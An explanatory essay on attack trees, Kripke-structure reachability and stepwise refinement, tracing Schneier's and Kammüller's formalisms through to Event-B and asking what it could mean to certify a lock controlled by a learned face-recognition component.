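# Attack trees and stepwise refinement: can they certify learned AI components?

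## What are attack trees, stepwise refinement and learned components?

An attack tree is a diagram that splits an attacker's goal into smaller and smaller goals, until each is a step that somebody could carry out. Security analysts use attack trees to look for ways into a system. In stepwise refinement, developers start from an abstract description of what a system should do and replace it with more and more concrete ones, proving at each step that the new description permits nothing the old one ruled out. Programming theorists devised this method so that a finished program would be correct because of how it was developed.

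*Dependability Engineering in Isabelle* (Kammüller, 2021) combines attack trees and stepwise refinement in a process called the Refinement-Risk cycle. Developers use each attack the analysis finds to determine what the next refinement must exclude. Isabelle is a proof assistant, which is software that checks every inference in the mathematical proofs people write in it.

Many systems now contain parts that nobody developed by such steps. A learned component, such as a neural network that recognises faces, gets its behaviour from training on data and not from a written specification. It is not obvious that a method built on specifications and proofs can be applied to such components at all. A story about a burglar and a safe can illustrate most of the ideas needed to find out.

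### The attack tree

Bruce Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, put "open the safe" at the root of a tree and four ways of doing it underneath. In outline:

- Open the safe
  - Pick the lock
  - Learn the combination
    - Find it written down
    - Get it from the owner
      - Threaten the owner
      - Blackmail the owner
      - Bribe the owner
      - Eavesdrop: listen to a conversation AND get the owner to say the combination in it
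  - Cut the safe open
  - Install the safe improperly, so that it opens easily later

Nearly all the branching points are OR nodes, where any one child is enough. Eavesdropping is an AND node because listening only works if the owner also says the combination.

The analyst marks each leaf possible or impossible and works upwards. An OR node is possible if at least one child is, and an AND node only if all its children are. With Schneier's illustrative marks, the only possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. Costs are calculated in much the same way, with an OR node taking the cost of its cheapest child and an AND node the sum of its children's costs. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a bribe of $20,000. Suppose the owner of the valuables pays the person who knows the combination so well that the bribe would have to be $80,000.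 The cheapest such attack then costs $60,000, presumably for hiring thugs to make threats, so an analyst who considered only bribery would overestimate how much the pay rise improves security.

To build an attack tree, one lists every attack one can think of, gives the tree to someone else, and repeats the process, possibly for months. Schneier calls his example tree for opening a safe incomplete and concedes that there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack. This matters more for proof than the arithmetic does, because a root marked "impossible" rules out only the attacks in the tree, and a burglar could use another.

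*DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces the origins of attack trees to fault trees, which reliability engineers were already using to work back from a feared failure to the faults that could cause it. It dates the security version to 1991, when Weiss introduced "threat logic trees", including one for gaining administrator privileges on a UNIX machine. According to *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), Weiss's formalism was the same as attack trees but went largely unnoticed until Schneier wrote about it. Kordy and colleagues credit the name "attack tree" to a 1998 paper by Salter and co-authors, though Schneier had already filed a patent application describing attack trees in December 1996.

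### States, transitions and what is reachable

An analyst who marks a leaf "possible" is relying on judgement. To replace the judgement by a proof, one needs a mathematical description of the safe itself, and a very small one will do to begin with. Let the safe have three states. In *locked*, the door is shut and the thief knows nothing. In *known*, the door is still shut but the thief has the combination. In *open*, the thief has opened the door. A transition is a step from one state to the next:

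- *locked* → *known* (the thief bribes the owner)
- *known* → *open* (the thief dials the combination)
- each state → itself (nothing happens)

The safe's initial state is *locked*. A Kripke structure is a set of states, some of them initial, together with a relation that fixes which state can follow which. Many textbooks also attach labels to the states. *Attack Trees in Isabelle* (Kammüller, 2018) omits labels and treats a property as the set of states in which it holds, so "the thief has the door open" is the set {*open*}.

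A path is a sequence of states in which each follows from the one before, and a state is reachable if some path leads to it from an initial state. *Hoare logic and Model checking*, Pichon-Pharabod's Cambridge lecture course, uses temporal logic notation in which E stands for "some path", A for "all paths", F for "at some point along the path" and G for "at every point along it". The formula EF *s* means that some path leads to a state in the set *s*, and AG *f* means that *f* holds in every reachable state.

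For the three-state safe, EF {*open*} is true, and the path *locked*, *known*, *open* proves it. If nobody can bribe the owner, the first transition disappears. Dialling the combination still leads from *known* to *open*, but no path from *locked* reaches *known*. EF {*open*} is then false and AG {*locked*, *known*} is true, so the door is shut in every reachable state.

These two facts are equivalent when there is one initial state, but not when there are several. Kammüller counts a formula as true of a Kripke structure only if it holds in every initial state. Suppose the unbribable owner sometimes leaves the combination on a note beside the safe, so that the system may start in *locked* or in *known*. EF {*open*} is still false of the structure, because *open* can't be reached from *locked*, but a thief who finds the note can open the safe. A false EF formula therefore shows only that the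 attack is impossible from at least one initial state. A defender should want to prove AG {*locked*, *known*}, which is false here because *open* can be reached from *known*.

In this model, the goal at the root of an attack tree becomes a set of states, and the leaves become transitions. Kammüller proved in Isabelle that a valid tree for the goal *s* implies EF *s*.

Cutting the safe open was one of the two feasible attacks in Schneier's tree, but the three-state model of the safe has no transition for it. The proof that the door stays shut therefore succeeds without ruling out this attack. Kammüller regards this as a known problem in practice, because attacks often come from "outside the model", through a fact or loophole that the specification's writers had not considered.

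### Two things called refinement

A specification usually leaves some choices open. Carroll Morgan's textbook *Programming from Specifications* treats a specification as a contract between a client and a programmer, and gives the example "make *y* a square root of *x*, provided *x* is not negative". If *x* is 4, the programmer may deliver 2 or −2. A second contract might promise the non-negative root, leaving only 2. The client loses nothing by accepting it, since a non-negative square root is still a square root. A third version can be an instruction that a computer executes, *y* := √*x*, if the programming language has such an operation.

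When *x* is negative, the first contract allows the program to return anything or never stop. A later version that defines how to handle negative numbers therefore also removes allowed behaviours, even though it looks like an addition.

Back (1980), in *Correctness Preserving Program Refinements*, attributes stepwise refinement chiefly to Edsger Dijkstra and Niklaus Wirth. Dijkstra hoped that if every step visibly preserved correctness, the final program would be correct by construction. Back objected that real steps are often far from trivial, so intuition is a poor judge of them. His remedy was a formal system for proving that each step preserves correctness. If each version refines the one before, the last refines the first, so nobody has to compare the finished program directly with the original specification.

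Deleting the bribe from the three-state safe was a refinement in this sense, because every path of the new safe was already a path of the old one. The concrete system often has different states from the abstract one. For example, it may have a state for each dial position where the abstract safe has only *locked*. The developers then supply an abstraction map, a function that sends each concrete state to the abstract state it represents.

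Writers on attack trees use "refinement" in a different sense. Kordy and colleagues say that analysts "refine" a goal when they split it into sub-goals. Kammüller uses the term the same way in the 2018 paper and writes the operation with ⊑, the sign that Morgan uses between programs, but notes that the splitting is purely syntactic. The abstract attack may be possible when the detailed one is not, and vice versa. The 2021 paper warns that this differs from refining a system. The two senses are easy to confuse because Wirth (1978), in *Program Development by Stepwise Refinement*, a reprint of a 1971 article, described program development as a series of decisions about breaking tasks into subtasks.

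Splitting "learn the combination" into "find it written down" and "get it from the owner" gives the analyst a more detailed list but doesn't change the safe. Changing the safe so that no single person holds the whole combination alters what can happen, so the two steps need different names. Splitting an attacker's goal is *goal decomposition*. *Refinement* is replacing a system description with a more concrete one that allows no behaviour the first one forbids.

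### Where a learned component fits badly

Now suppose a camera replaces the dial, with a neural network that is meant to accept the owner's face and reject everyone else's. The network maps images to decisions, and its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Training starts with more or less arbitrary values for these numbers. It then compares the network's decisions on example photographs with the right answers and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors, repeating this many times.

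The result of training is a definite function. Once its numbers are fixed, a mathematician can reason about it like any other function, and in principle it could be part of a Kripke structure. But refinement starts from a specification and checks each design decision against the previous version. Here there is no specification to start from, because nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show the owner. The training steps can't be checked this way either, because each is a small numerical adjustment to lower the average error rather than a design decision.

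Refinement is still possible, because it is a relation between two descriptions, wherever they came from, and a trained network may satisfy a specification written afterwards. Such a specification might require that a slight change in brightness never turns a rejection into an acceptance. Somebody then has to prove this of the finished network, without the intermediate versions that keep an ordinary development manageable. The property is useful but much weaker than "accepts only the owner", since a network that accepts everybody also satisfies it.

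### What "certified" can mean

Suppose the manufacturer advertises the new lock as certified. This might mean that someone has modelled the lock as a Kripke structure and proved an AG formula about it, for instance that in every reachable state the door is shut unless the network has accepted an image. The proof establishes this property for the model, but it applies to the real lock only as far as the model matches it, and the model still doesn't cover an attack with a cutting torch.

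The manufacturer may instead rely on test results. Suppose 10,000 strangers stood in front of the camera and the network rejected them all. If they were an independent random sample of the strangers who will turn up later, this result gives 95% confidence that the true rate of false acceptances is below about 3 in 10,000. A burglar who wears a mask of the owner's face breaks that condition by choosing the input deliberately, and an error rate averaged over ordinary strangers puts no limit on how often the mask will work. The same figure could be adequate for a door that only has to tell one innocent visitor from another.

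Finally, an authority may have approved the lock for sale or use. This approval can rest on proofs, tests, or documents about how the manufacturer works. Its legal effect may be the same in each case, but its value as evidence about the lock depends on what the authority examined. To keep these claims distinct, it is best to use *certify* only for proving a stated property under stated assumptions, and to call statistical support and regulatory approval by those names.

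Even with the word defined, there are two very different theorems one might try to prove about the lock. "The door never opens unless the network accepts" is a property of the controller and the bolt around the network. Its proof can allow the network to give either answer at any time, but relies on the assumption that only the controller moves the bolt. "The door never opens to a stranger" is a property of the whole lock, and proving it would require an assumption about the network's accuracy that is close to the theorem itself. The question of whether attack trees and refinement can certify "a system with a learned component" is therefore too open to answer unless it specifies which properties, of which part of the system, and under which assumptions.

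## When is an attack tree correct, and when is it complete?

An attack tree can be wrong because it includes an attack that would fail or omits one that would work. Analysts mostly look for both errors by rereading the tree. According to *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022), reviews had been the only justification for how analysts split goals into sub-goals. Doing better requires defining what a tree means and then comparing that meaning with the system.

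### The tree as a list of attacks

For Mauw and Oostdijk (2005), in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, a tree is a compact way of writing down a set of attacks. An attack is a collection of leaves that together satisfy the tree's ANDs and ORs. Here is a small tree for a safe in a locked office, with invented costs and chances of success:

- Steal the contents (AND)
  - Get into the office: $5,000, probability 0.5
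  - Open the safe (OR)
    - Cut it open: $30,000, probability 0.4
    - Bribe the owner for the combination: $20,000, probability 0.5

This tree contains two attacks, {office, cut} and {office, bribe}. The grouping into branches has no meaning, so two differently drawn trees are equivalent if they contain the same attacks. Mauw and Oostdijk gave two rewriting rules that flatten any tree into a list of its attacks. They proved that two trees are equivalent exactly when the rules, applied forwards or backwards, turn one into the other.

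The analyst can find the cheapest attack from the list or from the tree. The list gives min(5,000 + 30,000, 5,000 + 20,000) = 25,000. Working up the tree gives 5,000 + min(30,000, 20,000), which is also 25,000, because addition distributes over taking the minimum. Mauw and Oostdijk proved that the two methods agree whenever the operation for AND distributes over the one for OR and both operations are associative and commutative.

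Some sensible-looking quantities fail this condition. Their example is the cost of defence. To stop one attack, the owner blocks the step that is cheapest to block, and to stop all of them, the owner adds up those costs. If a better office lock costs $1,000 and every other defence costs more, the tree gives $1,000 but the list gives $2,000, because the list counts the lock once per attack.

Whether the tree and the list of attacks give the same probability depends on the question. Both give 0.5 × max(0.4, 0.5) = 0.25 for the single most likely attack. If the thief tries everything and the steps succeed independently, the tree gives a probability of 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 for opening the safe, and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for the whole theft. On the list, the two attacks have probabilities 0.2 and 0.25, and combining these as if they were independent gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.40. This is too high because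 both attacks begin with the same entry to the office, so a thief who can't get in fails at both.

### When two branches share a leaf

The same error can occur in the tree itself. Suppose the thief has to open the office door and switch off the alarm, and one stolen master key does both. The probability of stealing the key is 0.5. An analyst who puts this leaf under both arms of an AND and works upwards gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The right answer is 0.5, because a thief who has the key can do both.

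Whether 0.25 is a mistake depends on what the repeated leaf stands for. In Mauw and Oostdijk's semantics, an attack is a multiset, a collection in which an item can occur more than once, and the figure is right if the thief has to commit two separate thefts. They remark at the end of the paper that ordinary sets would also have worked if combining a value with itself always gave the same value back. Multiplying probabilities doesn't meet this condition, but combining skill levels does, since a theft that takes two steps of skill level 3 still takes skill level 3.

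Adding costs from the leaves upwards can also give the wrong answer. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) has an example with three leaves, *a*, *b* and *c*, that cost 3, 1 and 4. The goal requires *a* or *b*, and also *b* or *c*. Adding upwards counts *b* twice and gives 1 + 1 = 2, but *b* alone is enough and costs 1.

The remedy is to decide each shared leaf once. If the thief has the master key, both arms succeed, and otherwise neither does, so the probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The number of cases can double with each shared leaf. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) organises the cases in a binary decision diagram, a graph that merges cases with the same outcome. These diagrams are usually compact in practice but can grow exponentially. Finding a minimal attack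 in a tree with shared leaves is NP-hard, so no algorithm does it in polynomial time on every tree unless P equals NP. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that the simple upward calculation remains correct when combining a value with itself gives the same value under both operations, as with skill.

### Attacks in order

The set {office, bribe} doesn't record which step comes first. This doesn't matter when calculating cost, but it does for time, since a two-hour step and a three-hour step take three hours in parallel and five in sequence. Some steps also work only in one order. Analysts had therefore been informally using a third kind of node, the sequential AND (SAND), whose children must succeed from left to right. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) gave it a formal semantics by representing each attack as a graph of which step follows which. Two trees without SAND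 nodes are equivalent under this semantics exactly when they are equivalent under the older one.

Mantel and Probst (2019) instead write out the possible orders of the attack steps in *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees*. In their tree for robbing a cash machine, the branch for getting a bank card and its PIN yields four sequences. In two, the thief installs a card reader and copies the card, then gets the PIN from the card data or with a camera. In the other two, the thief takes the card and the PIN from a customer, in either order.

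Mantel and Probst also noticed that none of these definitions uses the root's label. If someone relabelled the root of the cash-machine tree "become king", its set of attacks would stay the same, because nothing in the semantics connects the leaves with the goal they are supposed to achieve.

They argue that there are several reasonable ways to make the connection. One must decide whether other people's actions may come between the attacker's, whether the attacker must keep the money or only hold it for a moment, and how certain it must be that the attack caused the success. These questions concern what happens in the system, so answering them requires a model of the system as well as a tree.

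### Kammüller's validity test

Kammüller provides that model with a Kripke structure. Every node of an Isabelle attack tree carries a pair (*I*, *s*), where *I* is the set of states from which the attack starts and *s* is the set it should reach. Three constructors build the trees: a base attack, which is a leaf, and AND and OR nodes, which each hold a list of subtrees. A recursive function then decides whether a tree is valid:

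- A base attack is valid if every state in *I* has a transition to some state in *s*.
- An AND node is valid if its children are valid and form a chain. The first child starts from exactly *I*, each later child starts from exactly the set its predecessor was to reach, and the last ends at exactly *s*.
- An OR node is valid if its children are valid, all end inside *s*, and between them deal with every state in *I*. Each child takes some of the starting states and leaves the rest to the children after it.
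- An AND or OR node with no children is valid if *I* is contained in *s*, because the attacker is already there.

In the three-state safe, the base attacks ({*locked*}, {*known*}) and ({*known*}, {*open*}) are both valid, and an AND node that lists them in this order is a valid tree for ({*locked*}, {*open*}). If nobody can bribe the owner, *locked* has no transition except to itself, so the first base attack is invalid, and so is the tree.

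These nodes differ slightly from Schneier's. His OR node is possible if at least one child is, but here every child must be valid, so the analyst has to remove "pick the lock" from the tree if nobody can pick it. The OR node here also serves more to divide up starting states than to list alternatives. Read literally, the definition doesn't allow a single OR node with three alternatives that all start from the same state, though it does allow them if one OR node is nested inside another.

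The AND node appears to be a sequential AND. Kammüller denies that this is a restriction, because the model's transitions can allow the steps in any order. A tree that shows two orders still needs a separate chain for each.

Kammüller proved two theorems about the test. The correctness theorem is that if a tree for (*I*, *s*) is valid, then EF *s* holds in the Kripke structure that has *I* as its initial states and contains everything reachable from them. This holds because a valid base attack supplies a one-step path from each of its starting states, an AND node joins such paths end to end, and an OR node ensures that each starting state has a path.

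The completeness theorem is the converse for finite, non-empty *I*. If EF *s* holds, then some valid tree for (*I*, *s*) exists. One can build such a tree by taking a path from each initial state to *s*, turning every step into a base attack, chaining each path's attacks together with an AND node, and collecting the chains under one OR node. *I* must be finite because an OR node has finitely many children, but the rest of the state space may be infinite.

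The Isabelle proofs of the two theorems are nearly 1,200 lines long and are public in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a library of machine-checked mathematics, as *Attack Trees in Isabelle for GDPR compliance of IoT healthcare systems* (Kammüller, 2020). Because validity is a recursive function, Isabelle can also turn the validity test into an ordinary program. *Higher Order Model Checking in Isabelle for Human Centric Infrastructure Security* (Kammüller, 2023) adds an executable version of the transitions for finite models, with a proof that it matches the original.

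EF *s* means that an attack is possible, however unlikely. Kammüller (2019), in *Attack Trees in Isabelle extended with Probabilities for Quantum Cryptography*, ran into this limit with a protocol in which Alice sends Bob secret bits encoded in photons. An eavesdropper who guesses which of two settings Alice used reads the bit correctly, and one who guesses wrong still has an even chance of getting it right. The attack tree is valid even with the wrong guess. Alice and Bob need to know the probability, so Kammüller extended the framework with probabilities over sequences of events.

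### Why "no valid tree" can hide an attack

A tree is valid only if every state in *I* has a path to *s*. EF *s* has the same requirement, so a defender whose system has several initial states can misread both.

In the example where the owner cannot be bribed but sometimes leaves a note beside the safe, ({*locked*, *known*}, {*open*}) has no valid tree, even though a thief who finds the note steals the contents. If the analyst asks about ({*known*}, {*open*}) instead, the attack appears, because a single base attack is a valid tree for that pair.

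This matters because Kammüller uses the correctness theorem in reverse to prove the absence of attacks. If EF *s* is false, there is no valid tree for (*I*, *s*). This inference is sound, but reading "no valid tree" as "no attack" needs care. Kammüller's example is a system that monitors Alzheimer's patients, with the claim that no attack changes who owns a patient's data. The model has a single initial state, so the two readings are equivalent in this case.

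For a model with several initial states, the analyst can test each one separately. If there is no valid tree for ({*i*}, *s*) for any initial state *i*, then by the completeness theorem EF *s* is false at every *i*. No path from any initial state leads into *s*, so AG holds for the set of states outside *s*. Proving that AG formula directly is equivalent and usually more natural.

### Two meanings of "complete"

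The completeness theorem guarantees that some valid tree exists whenever the goal is reachable from every initial state, but an analyst's tree can be valid and still omit attacks. For example, if we add a transition from *locked* straight to *open*, for a thief with a cutting torch, the tree containing only the bribe is still valid. Somebody who has to decide what to defend against needs a tree that is complete in the sense of containing every attack, and Kammüller's test doesn't check for this.

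Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy (2017), in *Is my attack tree correct?*, do define such a property. They too label nodes with states, giving each goal a precondition and a postcondition. But they interpret a goal as the set of all paths that lead from the one to the other. They can then compare the paths for a parent goal with the paths for its decomposition, meaning its children combined by OR, AND or SAND:

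| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Meet | At least one path achieves both the parent goal and the decomposition |
| Under-Match | Every path that achieves the decomposition achieves the parent goal |
| Over-Match | Every path that achieves the parent goal achieves the decomposition |
| Match | The two sets of paths are the same |

Their example is a building with two rooms and a safe in the inner one. The attacker starts outside and wants to reach the inner room without being detected by a camera. The tree has one branch for entering through a window and another for going through two locked doors with the camera switched off. Suppose the inner room also has a roof window, and both branches are written on the assumption that it is shut. Every path in the tree still leads to the safe, so the root has Under-Match. It lacks Over-Match, because an attacker who climbs in through the roof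 achieves the goal by a path that isn't in the tree.

The opposite happens lower in the original tree. The goal of entering by the doors requires the side window to be shut at the start. Its decomposition, "switch off the camera" AND "reach the room", also allows a path that begins with the window open. The decomposition therefore includes every path for the parent goal plus one that doesn't satisfy it, so this node has Over-Match without Under-Match.

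Audinot and colleagues recommend Under-Match for finding vulnerabilities and Over-Match for designing countermeasures. That seems right, since an attacker needs only one path that works, while a defender has to block them all. They regard Meet as the minimum for any tree. They expect trees drawn by people to have full Match only rarely, because experts' knowledge is incomplete and old trees are reused, but they did not measure how often it occurs.

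The two approaches also differ in how they treat initial states. Audinot and colleagues count a goal as admissible if at least one path achieves it. In the example with the note, one path from *known* to *open* therefore makes the goal "start in *locked* or *known*, end in *open*" admissible, whereas it fails Kammüller's test. On this point, Audinot and colleagues' convention is safer for a defender.

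Algorithms can decide all of the properties in polynomial time for OR and SAND nodes. For AND nodes, where the children's paths may overlap in many ways, deciding Meet is NP-complete and deciding Under-Match is co-NP-complete.

Even a perfect Match shows only that the tree agrees with the model. If the modeller and the analyst both forget the roof window, the tree still passes every test in the table. Kammüller's theorems have the same limit, because they relate trees to the transitions in the model. An attack on a learned component can therefore appear in a valid tree only if the model includes the corresponding mistake by that component.

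### How much drawn trees leave out

If reviewers can't be relied on to find missing branches, it would be useful to know how many are usually missing. There is little evidence on this, and most of it is indirect. *An Ontological Lens on Attack Trees* (Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of guidance on how to decompose a goal among the method's four main shortcomings, so different analysts would probably decompose the same goal differently.

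The best sign that expert-made collections have gaps comes from *SynAT* (2026), which builds attack trees automatically from programmers' online discussions. Huawei accepted 84.30% of its trees into the company's security knowledge base, which grew by 42.32% as a result. So a maintained collection had been missing many attacks that people were discussing in public. That figure is for a general library, though, and a tree for one system might have fewer or more gaps.

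Language models can now draft whole trees. In *ThreatForest*, Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, the source code of seven sample applications. They ran it once in a ten-stage pipeline and once in a single call. The pipeline's trees had an average of 240 attack steps per application, covering 89 distinct techniques from a public catalogue, while the single call's had 87 steps, covering about 29 techniques. Unless most of the extra steps are padding, the single call left out much that the same model could produce.

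Padding probably doesn't fully explain the pipeline's larger trees, since a panel of language models scored them 0.64 and the single call's trees 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is acceptable and 0.75 is good. But a larger tree can still be far from complete. The pipeline produced exactly twelve threats for every application, from a chatbot to a travel-booking service, which suggests that the number depends more on the pipeline than on the applications. Leo and colleagues did not compare the trees with known attacks on the seven systems, and they don't claim formal soundness. Their automatic checks catch missing fields and broken references, but they don't catch a well-formed step that makes no sense.

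*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) provides 6,366 records of attacks on language models themselves, drawn from 932 research papers, and a taxonomy with 507 leaves. An analyst could compare an attack tree with these records. Any recorded attack missing from the tree may be a gap, but even a tree that includes them all could miss an attack that nobody has published.

Other experiments measure whether the attacks that language models write are internally consistent. *CVE2AP* (2026) has language models turn descriptions of known software vulnerabilities into attack paths in a planning language, where each action has preconditions and effects. At best, 86.9% of outputs had correct syntax and 78.6% could be solved by a planner. Solvability is similar to Kammüller's validity because it means that the steps lead to the goal in the planning model as written, but it does not guarantee that the planning model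 fits the software. Estimates of that fit varied widely by method, from 53.8% using the similarity of the text's numerical representations to 93.1% when a language model acted as the expert.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compares models' attack graphs with those of human experts and finds large differences between models. For one exercise, GPT-4o's graph had four nodes and left out the target's network address, while o3's had six and included everything essential.

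All these studies assess attack trees against another list of attacks or a judge's opinion. Nobody has a list of every attack on a real system, so the fraction that a tree covers can't be calculated. A finite model, however, has a definite set of reachable states and transitions, so software could count the ways of reaching the goal that a person's or a language model's tree leaves out, though none of these studies did this.

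## What does a refinement step guarantee?

When developers change a system to block an attack, they need to know whether the properties they have already proved still hold. For programs, they can use the refinement calculus to find out. Marsh (1999), in *Program Refinement using a Universal Law*, credits the calculus to Back, Morgan and Morris, who put specifications and programs into a single language so that a partly developed program can contain both. Kammüller's refinement of Kripke structures gives a different guarantee, and comparing it with the original calculus makes it easier to see what that guarantee lacks.

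### Weakest preconditions and specifications

The calculus builds on Dijkstra's idea of the weakest precondition. *InvWeaver* (2026) defines wp(*S*, *Q*) as the set of all starting states from which the program *S* is certain to finish in a state that satisfies *Q*. For an assignment, one replaces the variable in *Q* with its new value. For example, wp(*x* := *x* + 1, *x* ≤ 10) is *x* + 1 ≤ 10, or *x* ≤ 9. For two programs in sequence, one works backwards from the end, so wp(*S*; *T*, *Q*) is wp(*S*, wp(*T*, *Q*)).

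A program *T* refines *S*, written *S* ⊑ *T*, if wp(*S*, *Q*) implies wp(*T*, *Q*) for every goal *Q*. A client who can rely on *S* to achieve a goal can then also rely on *T* to achieve it. Back and von Wright (1997) prove in *Refinement Calculus* that *T* refines *S* exactly when *T* is correct for every pair of precondition and postcondition for which *S* is correct.

Morgan writes a specification as *w*:[*pre*, *post*]. If *pre* holds at the start, the program must finish with *post* true, and it may change only the variables in *w*. Such a specification guarantees a goal *Q* if *pre* holds and every value of *w* that satisfies *post* also satisfies *Q*. Two laws follow:

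- **Weaken precondition.** If *pre* implies *pre′*, then *w*:[*pre*, *post*] ⊑ *w*:[*pre′*, *post*]. The new program works in at least as many situations.
- **Strengthen postcondition.** If *post′* implies *post*, then *w*:[*pre*, *post*] ⊑ *w*:[*pre*, *post′*]. The new program promises at least as much.

Any terminating program that changes only *w* refines *w*:[true, true]. At the other extreme, some specifications can't be satisfied by any program. The specification *y*:[*x* ≥ 0, *y*² = *x*] requires a square root of a non-negative real number. The first law lets a developer weaken its precondition to "true", but then the program would have to find a real square root of −1. Morgan calls such specifications infeasible, or miracles, and doesn't require a check for them at every step. No code refines a miracle, so a developer who creates one gets stuck and loses time, but never ends up with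 a wrong program.

*Unifying Semantic Foundations for Automated Verification Tools in Isabelle/UTP* (2019) proves many of Morgan's laws in Isabelle for a version of the specification statement that doesn't require termination.

The laws are useful because developers can apply them to one part of a program and leave the rest alone. Refinement is monotonic, so if the new part refines the old one, the new program refines the old program. In a sequence, if *T* ⊑ *T′*, then *S*; *T* ⊑ *S*; *T′*, and the same is true inside conditionals and loops. The sequence rule holds because *T′* achieves *Q* from every state from which *T* does. If *S* always ends in a state from which *T* achieves *Q*, then *T′* achieves *Q* from that state too.

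### Deriving an integer square root

Morgan's case study starts from the assignment *r* := ⌊√*s*⌋, which sets *r* to the largest whole number not exceeding the square root of *s*. Both variables are natural numbers. Morgan assumes the computer has neither a square-root nor a rounding operation, so the developer has to remove both.

1. By the definitions of the two operations, the assignment equals *r*:[true, *r*² ≤ *s* < (*r* + 1)²].
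2. The developer adds a variable *q* for the upper bound and strengthens the postcondition to *r*² ≤ *s* < *q*² and *r* + 1 = *q*. The two bounds can now start far apart and move together.
3. Let *I* stand for *r*² ≤ *s* < *q*². The task splits into making *I* true and then reaching *r* + 1 = *q* without losing *I*. Setting *q* to *s* + 1 and *r* to 0 does the first part.
4. A loop does the second part. While *r* + 1 ≠ *q*, its body must preserve *I* and reduce *q* − *r*. Since *I* implies that *q* is larger than *r*, the difference can't shrink forever, so the loop terminates.
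5. The body picks a number *p* strictly between *r* and *q*. If *s* < *p*², then *q* := *p* preserves *I*, and otherwise *r* := *p* does.
6. The midpoint, rounded down, is a suitable *p*.

The result is a program that a computer can run:

```
q, r := s + 1, 0
while r + 1 ≠ q:
    p := (q + r) ÷ 2
    if s < p²:  q := p
    else:       r := p
```

For *s* = 29, *p* takes the values 15, 7, 3, 5 and 6, and the loop stops with *r* = 5. Step 6 also illustrates monotonicity. The developer could replace the midpoint with *p* := *r* + 1, which satisfies the same specification, without rechecking the loop. Only the speed would differ. For *s* = 1,000,000, the midpoint needs about 20 rounds and *r* + 1 needs about 1,000.

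The guarantee depends on somebody proving the condition attached to each step. Back and von Wright derive a similar program in their 1997 draft, with bounds *l* and *r*, but they leave the details of one step as an exercise, and that step is faulty. It compares *s* with (*l* + *r*)²/4 instead of with the square of the rounded midpoint, and the two differ when *l* + *r* is odd. If division rounds down, their procedure for the square root of 4 starts with the bounds 0 and 5, finds that 25/4 is greater than 4, and lowers the upper bound to 2. This breaks the invariant, because 4 is not less than 2², and the procedure returns 1.

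### Changing the data

So far the variables have kept their meaning from one version to the next. In data refinement, developers also change how the system represents its data. Kammüller gives the example of replacing a set with a list. The set {1, 2, 3} can become a list in any of six orders, or a longer list if repeats are allowed.

Event-B, a modelling language for systems that may run forever, has a standard procedure for such changes. An Event-B model, called a machine, consists of variables and events. Each event has a guard, the condition under which it can happen, and an action that updates the variables. *Failure divergence refinement for Event-B* (Stock, Leuschel and Mashkoor, 2025) uses a vending machine as its example. The abstract version counts coins and has a single number, *stock*, for the drinks. The concrete version counts *soda* and *water* separately and adds an event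 in which the customer selects a drink. The invariant *soda* + *water* = *stock* links the two versions.

To show that the second machine refines the first, developers discharge a list of proof obligations. Cataño (2025), in *pyeb*, describes the main ones, which look like this for the vending machine:

| Obligation | What developers must prove | In the vending machine |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant preservation | Every event keeps the invariants true | Restocking sets *soda* to 2 and *water* to 1, which matches a *stock* of 3 |
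| Guard strengthening | A concrete event can happen only when its abstract event can | If the machine can sell a soda, it holds a coin and at least one drink |
| Simulation | The concrete action does something the abstract action allows | Selling a soda removes one drink and one coin, like the abstract sale |
| Feasibility | Every non-deterministic action has some possible outcome | Every action here has exactly one outcome |
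| Decreasing variant | Events that must not go on forever reduce a number that has a lower limit | The customer can't select a second drink before the first sale |

The guard for selling a soda checks only that the customer has selected one. The developers therefore need another invariant to prove guard strengthening, namely that any selected drink is in stock and paid for. Selecting a drink has no counterpart in the abstract machine, so it must leave *coin* and the total number of drinks unchanged.

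Much of this work is automatic. Cataño's tool reads models written in Python, generates the obligations and passes them to Z3, a program that decides logical formulas. The tool verified five small algorithms, including an integer square root. Unlike Morgan's method, Event-B requires a feasibility proof during refinement, which exposes any miracle early.

### Kammüller's relation

Kammüller's relation is closer to Event-B than to the refinement calculus, because it compares systems by the states they can reach. Kammüller (2020), in *A Formal Development Cycle for Security Engineering in Isabelle*, gave an early version, and the 2021 paper uses the same definition. Take an abstract Kripke structure *K*, a concrete one *K′*, and an abstraction map *E* from the states of *K′* to those of *K*. Then *K′* refines *K* if the following holds for every initial state *i* of *K′* and every state *t*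 that *K′* can reach from *i*:

- *E*(*i*) is an initial state of *K*, and
- *K* can reach *E*(*t*) from *E*(*i*) in zero or more steps.

For the vending machine, *E* would add *soda* and *water* and discard the customer's selection. The words "zero or more" mean that one concrete step can correspond to several abstract steps or to none.

Proving something about every reachable state can be laborious. Kammüller therefore also proved that it is enough to check that *E* sends initial states to initial states and that, whenever *K′* can step from *s* to *t*, *K* can step from *E*(*s*) to *E*(*t*).

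The main theorem applies when *K′* refines *K* and every initial state of *K* is the image of some initial state of *K′*. In that case, if EF *s* holds in *K′*, then EF *E*(*s*) holds in *K*, where *E*(*s*) is the set of images of the states in *s*. An attack on the concrete system *K′* therefore always has a counterpart in the abstract system *K*.

The condition on initial states is needed because an EF formula has to hold from all of them. For example, the safe with the unbribable owner and the note starts in *locked* or in *known*. A second version that always starts in *known* refines the first. EF {*open*} is true of the second version but false of the first. The theorem doesn't apply because no initial state of the second version maps to *locked*.

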